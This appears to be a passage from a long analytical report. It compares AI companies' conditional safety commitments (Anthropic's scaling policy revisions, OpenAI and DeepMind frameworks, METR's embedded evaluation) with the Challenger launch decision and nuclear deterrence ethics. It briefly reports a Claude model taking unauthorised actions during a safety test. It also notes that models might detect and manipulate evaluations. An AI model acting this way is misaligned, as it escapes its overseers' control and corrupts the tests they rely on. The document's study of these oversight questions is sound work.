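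Anthropic's models were also approaching another of its old thresholds. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. The old policy required Anthropic, once a model crossed this threshold, to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

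Williams and Freund note another argument for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Any institution that decides for itself whether the conditions for acting on its promise have been met has this problem.

Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy count against the conditional-safeguards argument as it stood in 2023. The argument assumes that the institution will recognise danger in time, which is doubtful if a company can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. It also assumes that the institution will then add adequate protections or stop. If no company can build the necessary protections alone, the argument depends on the institution stopping, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own.

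### What still binds

By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern *highly capable* models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

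| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
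| A rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. This gap is serious because Anthropic expects such a race, and that is where competition erodes safety most. OpenAI was level with Anthropic in October 2026, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that no rival was close behind. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead would also end once it lost the lead. A company two months ahead could stop for about two months before its rivals caught up and the promise no longer applied.

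Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Since April the policy has also stated that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, which is worth stating but doesn't commit the company to pausing.

The firmest remaining commitments cover existing protections and disclosure. Anthropic must keep its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they were. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must have outsiders review any report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. About once a year it must pay a third party to check whether it followed its procedures.

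Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. People who don't profit from the decision therefore have some say in it, but they usually don't make it. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect.

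### Broken promise or honest correction?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. He still expects the policy to influence what Anthropic does, but puts less weight than usual on its exact wording.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would leave less careful companies in front. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option and stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections.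 They had also doubted that it would ever pause.

They still have several complaints. Many people thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Anthropic could also have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases its most capable models.

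Both sides have a point, because they are judging the policy for different purposes. Version 3.0 is probably an improvement for someone who wants to know what Anthropic is doing, but it offers less to someone who wants to know whether the company is justified in carrying on. Admitting that it might not stop is honest, but doesn't make the work any safer. In 2023 the company's defenders could say that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whereas now they can say that it will publish its assessment of the risk and might pause.

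The new policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, which can produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. To judge whether the system succeeded, the company compared it with outsiders who had tried to do the same for rewards. But Anthropic could meet this goal without halting anything, so meeting it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a goal required it to stop.

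### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

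OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement gives outsiders something to check, but staying more protective than the other developer is a weak constraint if that developer has almost no safeguards. For example, very modest safeguards would be enough to exceed those of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that refused no hazardous tasks.

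Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't attach conditions like OpenAI's, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had used this exception.

OpenAI starts from strict requirements and may loosen them, while Anthropic now starts from looser ones and may tighten them if its rivals are careful or far behind. Each company's restraint therefore depends partly on that of others. Promises like these could help in a trust dilemma, but only if companies can see what the others are doing. Otherwise each can assume the worst about its rivals and relax its own requirements.

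### When companies did hold back

Companies have withheld models several times. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built a model of similar size. OpenAI was mocked for the delay but otherwise lost little, and it gained some evidence about the danger, which is how the argument is supposed to work.

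Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, is a more expensive example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, the company held the model back for four months for safety reasons. Amodei also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control. Both decisions presumably cost the company sales.

In August 2026 Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model still treated the environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses at both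 companies but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack includes a small if-then commitment. Its new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. An expensive run can then be paused without anyone having to make that difficult decision. But the tools can only respond to behaviour they detect, and staff still decide when the work resumes.

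Anthropic announced further delays on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had held back new models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. The classifier delay comes close to a binding condition, since Anthropic postponed the launch when its classifiers fell short of a standard, although outsiders don't know exactly what that standard was.

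*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no particular incident prompted this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same account, but CyberScoop treats the six-week delay in the headline as a delay to release. Nolan adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

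Amodei calls the delays to release and internal use costly, but Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought a reputation for caution was worth having. Either way, the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its customers to OpenAI. Most of these decisions were also voluntary, not required by any published trigger. They are good evidence that AI companies sometimes hold back, but weaker evidence that they will do so when a written condition requires it.

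### The shuttle's launch constraint

NASA had a written condition of this kind for the space shuttle and flew anyway. The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters made of segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against burning gas, the second as a backup. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second.

That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, the shuttle could not fly until engineers fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights, and then for Challenger's final flight. On 28 January 1986, another booster joint failed in cold weather, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on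 board.

NASA had set the trigger in advance, and its inspections had found the damage. But the manager who imposed the constraint could also waive it, and he was responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and found that Mulloy and his colleagues had mostly followed the rules. She had begun with roughly the view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but she rejected it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A waiver was an official procedure that required an engineering argument, and the managers had one each time. After the April flight, for example, engineers concluded that an inadequate leak test had failed to reveal a badly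 sealed ring, and they made the test stricter.

Vaughan calls what happened the *normalization of deviance*. When the rings first showed damage that the design did not allow for, engineers studied it and decided the joint still had enough margin. The next successful flight seemed to prove them right, so they accepted similar damage as normal, and later somewhat worse damage. Schedule pressure affected what people regarded as normal, so nobody had to choose between the schedule and safety. The evidence was scattered across offices and memos, and few people saw the whole pattern.

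On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised against flying in such cold. They could not prove that the cold would make the joint fail, and when NASA's managers challenged them, their own bosses overruled them. NASA should have had to show that the launch was safe, but in effect the burden of proof fell on the engineers who opposed it.

Anthropic faced the same burden-of-proof question when its biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. In May 2025 it acted cautiously and added the protections. Its policy revisions are more worrying from Vaughan's point of view. Anthropic has published nine versions in under three years, with a sensible explanation for nearly every change, but engineers also had a sensible explanation for each shuttle flight. One should therefore judge the revisions together as well as one by one. Anthropic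 does publish its changes and its reasons, whereas NASA's senior managers never heard of the waivers.

### What evaluators inside a laboratory can check

In October 2026 Anthropic began admitting outside evaluators, as it had promised, starting with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything that bears on its decisions, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

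METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

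A company can cross the policy's threshold for automated research by doubling the pace of AI progress, which means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold (nine times nine). In its main finding, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic may measure the normal pace differently, but uncertainty this large makes it very hard to say whether a company has reached a threshold of 2.

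Evaluators can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have made this criticism without inside access.

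The criticism appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it concerned. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, it had by then made progress that would once have taken more than seven months. An evaluator who reports this late can do little to inform the decision, though the report can still correct the public record.

Readers also have to take much on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important evidence that the evaluators could and could not discuss. They were free to publish their broad conclusions about risk and to say whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but outsiders still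 cannot fully check the reasoning.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank.

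Gyges is right that METR can't stop a launch, but METR publicly questioned how Anthropic had judged its own threshold, which a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. Evaluators like METR can check whether a company keeps the logs it promised, follows its own procedures and describes its tests honestly, but they can't verify that it would stop under pressure, because that is a prediction about people that its records can't settle. They may also share the company's blind spots. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models may become able to detect and manipulate tests, in which case even an evaluator with full access could see misleading results.

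### What would show that the promise had failed?

The premise that institutions will recognise danger in time would be false if evaluators found that a model had clearly crossed a published threshold months before its developer noticed. METR's finding about the July models is only weak evidence of this, because METR called the crossing only plausible and agreed that the risk was low. A serious attack or accident involving an ability that a company's tests had recently ruled out would be stronger evidence against the premise.

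A company that reached its own threshold and carried on unchanged would disprove the premise that it will act. Outsiders should also count it against a company if it loosens a threshold just as its models approach that threshold. Anthropic looks bad on this test because it changed its research threshold in February 2026, though its voluntary sabotage report makes it look somewhat better. The stronger claim, that Anthropic would pause alone whenever its safeguards fell behind, needs no further test because Anthropic has withdrawn that commitment.

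Anthropic's promise to stop faces a modest test in January 2027. Amodei has said that the company could extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If METR reported serious unfinished work and Anthropic began training anyway, that would count against the promise. Extending the delay while OpenAI released a better model would be stronger evidence for the promise than any pause so far. But Anthropic has not published what would satisfy it, so outsiders will learn very little if it simply starts training on schedule.

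Amodei's broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, is even harder to test because outsiders cannot observe what the company's leaders believe. Anthropic could make the promise testable by publishing which results would change their minds, such as repeated failures to remove deception from a model, and letting evaluators report when those results appear.

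## How do defence ministries justify weapons that could cause catastrophe?

The benefit of nuclear deterrence comes from the danger. An enemy who knew that Britain would never fire its missiles would have no reason to fear them, so a government that removed all risk of firing them would also lose the protection it says they provide. Anthropic, by contrast, would keep every benefit it hopes for if it found a way to make its models perfectly safe.

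A nuclear threat can deter an attacker even if the government making it would very probably not carry it out, as long as the attacker believes there is some chance that it would. Suppose an attacker values the territory it could seize at 1 and the damage from a nuclear reply at 100. Attacking is then a bad bet if the attacker puts the chance of a reply above 1%. A perfect bluff would be enough in principle, but to make the bluff convincing, a government has to train crews, write target plans and keep a submarine at sea, which gives it a force that can start a nuclear war.

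A launch in response to a faulty warning deters nobody, so governments can mostly try to prevent such accidents without giving anything up. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling noticed an exception: in a crisis, a state can pressure its opponent by letting the risk of losing control rise. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

### The case in official words

Britain's Ministry of Defence argues in *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government booklet of August 2026, that nuclear weapons deter possible attackers, who know that the costs of attacking Britain "would far outweigh any benefit that they could hope to achieve". The ministry promises to keep only as much destructive power as deterrence requires, and to consider using its nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. It deliberately does not say when,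 how or on what scale it would use them. It answers people who want Britain to disarm first by pointing out that Britain has the smallest stockpile of the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that its past reductions "have not led others to follow suit".

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces puts more weight on certainty. The June 2026 edition of its *La dissuasion nucléaire française* says that nuclear weapons can do damage far greater than anything an aggressor could gain, and that the certainty of suffering this damage makes the aggressor give up. The ministry refuses to treat them as battlefield weapons or tools of coercion. France deliberately leaves its vital interests undefined. If an enemy misjudged them, the president could order a single nuclear strike as a warning, which France would not repeat.

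President Macron was blunter in his March speech beside the submarine, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026). He said that to be free, one must be feared, and that no state France struck would recover, however vast. He ordered an increase in the number of warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, and said France would stop publishing the total. One of his reasons was that conflicts are now more likely to cross the nuclear threshold. He also acknowledged that nuclear weapons raise moral questions that strategy alone can't answer, and said people should keep discussing how to limit their use, with a world free of them as the eventual goal.

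The United States has no equally recent public statement of its whole policy. It completed its last formal Nuclear Posture Review in late 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" this year instead, Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In testimony to Congress in April, Kadlec (2026), the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, promised to maintain the world's "most robust, credible, and modern" deterrent.

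Elbridge Colby, the under secretary leading the review, has been more open about the weakness of the largest threats. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him as saying in August that using strategic weapons could bring "a catastrophe whose costs are way out of proportion" to what the war was about. More plausibly, he added, political leaders would refuse to use them. He therefore wants limited options that a president could rationally choose and that might keep a war from escalating. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes a May speech in which Colby described the problem as defending interests that are important "but nevertheless not existential" against nuclear-armed rivals. Few rivals would believe that America would risk its own destruction for such interests.

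A senior Pentagon official warned the same August that a regional war in which someone uses nuclear weapons locally and others escalate is a greater danger than a surprise mass attack, according to IANS's *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). Colby's supporters can cite this as a reason to have a proportionate reply ready, while his critics can answer that such a war is most likely to begin with the weapons he wants. Macron rejects graduated nuclear retaliation altogether, so two allied governments disagree about which threats are safest to make.

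All three governments claim that fear of retaliation prevents attacks, and that their countries would be in more danger without it. They also assume that threatening mass killing for this purpose is permissible.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined someone whose only likely way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack is to intend to retaliate against innocent people if it comes. Once the attack has happened, retaliation would only kill more people, so it would be wrong. Most people accept what Kavka called the *wrongful intentions principle*, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. On that principle, the defender may not form the intention. But forming it seems right if it would very probably save millions of lives and the defender would very probably never have occasion to act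 on it.

Kavka gave up the principle that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act in cases of deterrence. Intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, but a deterrent intention also has what he called autonomous effects. The enemy reacts to it even if no one ever retaliates, and the defender adopts it to avoid having to retaliate. But a good and rational leader would know that there will be no good reason to retaliate after an attack, and so might be unable to form the intention at all. Kavka concluded that it could be right for such a leader to try to become a worse person in order to form it.

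The British philosopher Anthony Kenny rejects this kind of reasoning in *The Logic of Deterrence* (Kenny, 1985). *The Times* had attributed a similar argument to a priest, Gerard Hughes, that intending an immoral act cannot be immoral if it is the only way to prevent a disaster. Kenny thinks a reply by Bishop B. C. Butler was decisive. Butler argued that nobody can intend to respond to something they are certain will never happen, so a government that was sure that deterrence would work would have no such intention. But no government can be sure, so the intention is real. Kenny adds that a conditional intention is acceptable only if the act would be acceptable once the condition was met. For example, it is acceptable to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts them, because it is acceptable to imprison convicted people.

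This doesn't refute Kavka, who agrees that the intention is real and that retaliation would be wrong. Facts about missiles can't settle the two philosophers' disagreement, which is about whether to judge an intention by the act it aims at or by the results of having it.

Kenny has a better argument about the people who operate the weapons. He concedes that leaders needn't intend to retaliate. It may be enough that the weapons exist and nobody knows what would happen, which McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, called "existential" deterrence. But a country has this deterrent only if everyone in the chain of command is willing to kill millions of non-combatants when ordered. Kenny thinks soldiering is an honourable profession, and he finds it horrible that this willingness has become a mark of the good serviceman.

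British practice supports his point. Each prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has wiped out the government, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. Denis Healey, a defence secretary in the 1960s who would have had to decide whether to retaliate if the prime minister was dead, said many years later that he would not have done so. Moscow didn't know this, so it could still fear retaliation. The crews didn't know it either and had to be ready to fire.

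A defender could reply that the crews need only be willing to attack military targets. Kenny says the most powerful ethical defence of deterrence rests on a limited attack on armed forces, transport and industry, since this might do less harm than the conquest it prevented. He still rejects this defence. A British government exercise assumed that no bombs fell on inner London, yet five million people in the London area would have died within two months, according to a study of the scenario's consequences. Kenny expected a similar attack on the Soviet Union and its allies to kill tens of millions. The enemy might also answer a limited attack with an unlimited one.

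Kenny concluded that the largest threats are not credible, and that limited ones depend on keeping a nuclear war under control, which hardly anyone in charge believes is possible. America now has some lower-yield warheads, which weakens his objection about casualties, at least if only a few are used, but not his objection about escalation, because the enemy would still decide how to respond.

### The bishops' conditions

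Kenny was partly answering leaders of his former church (he had been a Catholic priest), who condemned nearly all uses of nuclear weapons but not the possession of them. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that, in current conditions, deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards progressive disarmament. On 3 May 1983, in *The Challenge of Peace*, America's Catholic bishops gave it their "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They set these conditions:

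- Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. Plans to fight a prolonged nuclear war, or to win one, are unacceptable.
- A country may have enough weapons to deter an attack but must not seek superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, and the government must judge each new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

The bishops also opposed starting a nuclear war under any circumstances they could foresee, and called for a halt to new weapons, deep cuts to existing arsenals and a complete ban on testing. Their position resembles the conditional-safeguards argument, except that the conditions came from outsiders who could withdraw their approval but had no power over the missiles.

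In 1988 the bishops reviewed American policy and renewed their conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence, although they criticised several weapons programmes and wanted much more progress on arms control. In 1993, after the Cold War had ended, they wrote that eliminating nuclear weapons "is more than a moral ideal; it should be a policy goal". In 1998 about 75 American bishops in the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi condemned deterrence as the United States practised it. They argued that the government now planned to keep its weapons indefinitely, so deterrence was no longer a step towards disarmament. The bishops' conference as a whole did not join them.

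At a Vatican conference on disarmament on 10 November 2017, Pope Francis mentioned the risk of an accidental detonation and said that the threat to use nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". The Holy See had ratified the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons that September. Francis may have concluded that John Paul's condition had failed, since 35 years had passed and the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals. But he also objected to the climate of fear that the weapons create, and that objection would hold even if disarmament were going well.

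Current policies do badly by the conditions the bishops attached to their approval of deterrence in 1983. Britain and France come closest to meeting the second, because neither tries to match Russia's arsenal. The third, progress towards disarmament, is much harder to reconcile with what governments are doing. The UK government calls disarmament "a core part of our deterrence policy", but it is developing a replacement warhead and building four submarines to enter service from the 2030s. France is adding warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Macron predicted that the next half-century would be an age of nuclear weapons. Each government can reply that its rivals have made disarmament impossible for now, which may excuse the failure to disarm but does not meet the bishops' condition.

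### What 81 quiet years prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is surprisingly weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low, though it is often the first thing people mention in defence of deterrence. If the risk were 1% every year and each year were independent, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%.

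| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk as high as 5%, but it barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Someone who began by thinking those two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one, although they imply very different chances of catastrophe over the next century. The real risk also varies over time, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years since.

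Near misses provide more information about the risk. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Kenny describes two American false alarms. In 1979 an operator's mistake led to a message that the country was under nuclear attack, and fighters took off from three bases. Several months later a failed computer chip caused a similar alarm, and crews readied 100 B-52 bombers for take-off.

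On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. Sunlight on high clouds had probably caused the satellites' error. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a launch.

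Analysts dispute how close these incidents came to war. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many dangerous failures in American nuclear operations, including some that the safety systems had made worse. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that people exaggerate the danger in most of the famous cases, since several safeguards still stood between the error and a launch. Petrov, for instance, could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Sagan and Tertrais could both be right about different incidents. A false alarm that staff catch is evidence that the checks work, but also of how often they are needed.

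### Estimates of the yearly risk

In 2008 the American engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to full-scale war. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6% a year, that could have started such a crisis, and one of the three did. He judged that 10% to 50% of these crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10% to 50% of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. The first two figures come from very few historical events, and the last two are guesses. He left out every other route to nuclear war, so the total risk would be higher.

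Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons because of a false warning. They combined American records of warning-system alarms from 1977 to 1983 with assumptions about how leaders would respond. Their median estimate was about 1% a year, with a 90% range of about 0.02% to 7%. The estimate was much lower when they assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis.

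In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey in which 110 experts and 41 people with excellent records in forecasting contests estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the forecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

These studies measure different events, so one can't simply average them. They suggest that 1% a year is a serious estimate rather than an alarmist one, though probably towards the high end. The British booklet, the French brochure and Macron's speech give no such estimate, though the booklet and the speech describe how rivals' arsenals are growing.

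### Did deterrence prevent large wars?

The best evidence for deterrence is that the great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and none afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades, with armies facing each other across Germany, but never fought a major war. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this "the long peace" and attributed it partly to nuclear weapons. Leaders in 1914 could imagine a short, victorious war, which is much harder to imagine when the enemy can destroy one's cities within an hour.

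The political scientist John Mueller replied in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant, because the memory of the Second World War and the fear of another were enough to keep both sides cautious. Bundy, whom Kenny quotes, accepted that the Soviet Union had hardly ever used force against NATO, but said the assumption that nuclear weapons were indispensable to this restraint was "not open to proof".

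Statistical studies haven't settled whether nuclear weapons deter war. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined earlier work which implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight each other. With better methods, they found no statistically significant difference. The data can't support anything like the earlier claim, but few states have nuclear weapons and wars between states are rare, so a deterrent effect could have gone undetected. India and Pakistan fought a war in Kashmir in 1999, the year after both had tested nuclear weapons, although they kept it limited.

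On the generous assumption that nuclear weapons prevent every world war, and that one killing 50 million people would otherwise happen every 50 years on average, deterrence saves an average of a million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, the policy saves more people than it kills only if the yearly risk of such a war is below 0.2%. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. With five billion deaths, the limit drops to 0.02%, the bottom of Hellman's range. The published estimates don't show that the risk is that low.

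But this compares the present world with one where nobody has nuclear weapons, which no government can bring about alone. Britain has to compare keeping its weapons with giving them up while Russia keeps about 4,000. The UK government argues that giving them up under those conditions would make neither Britain nor its allies safer. This argument is stronger than a general defence of deterrence, because one country's disarmament would remove only part of the danger.

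Kenny thinks the comparison still favours disarming. A country without nuclear weapons gives its enemies less reason to strike it, and if necessary it could avoid an attack by giving in. He thinks the main danger of disarmament is having to surrender to a threat, which is terrible but much less so than nuclear war. He wrote this when surrender meant Soviet rule. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and Russia later invaded, so people there might weigh the alternatives differently. However, it is unclear whether Ukraine could have kept and operated those warheads, so its case is weaker evidence than people often suppose.

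### The Pentagon and imperfect alignment

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, adopted an AI strategy in a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum is at most a borderline case of acknowledged catastrophic risk, because he didn't mention catastrophe. But it compares two risks, as a benefit argument must, and the comparison applies to weapons.

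The sentence comes under the heading "Speed Wins". Just before it, Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells officials that the speed at which they learn and adopt new systems should be treated as decisive. Just after it, he orders them to measure how fast the leading projects deploy AI. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in law, and his list of obstacles to remove includes testing and certification. One of the projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks.

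Hegseth never defines "alignment". In AI research, the word means getting a system to try to do what its designers or users intend. He probably means this, since he is discussing the risks of fielding AI quickly. But elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" in the bureaucratic sense of being consistent with a policy, and "imperfect alignment" could conceivably mean that offices haven't fully agreed on a plan. Critics who quote the sentence as an admission that the Pentagon will field AI that disobeys its users could therefore be misreading it.

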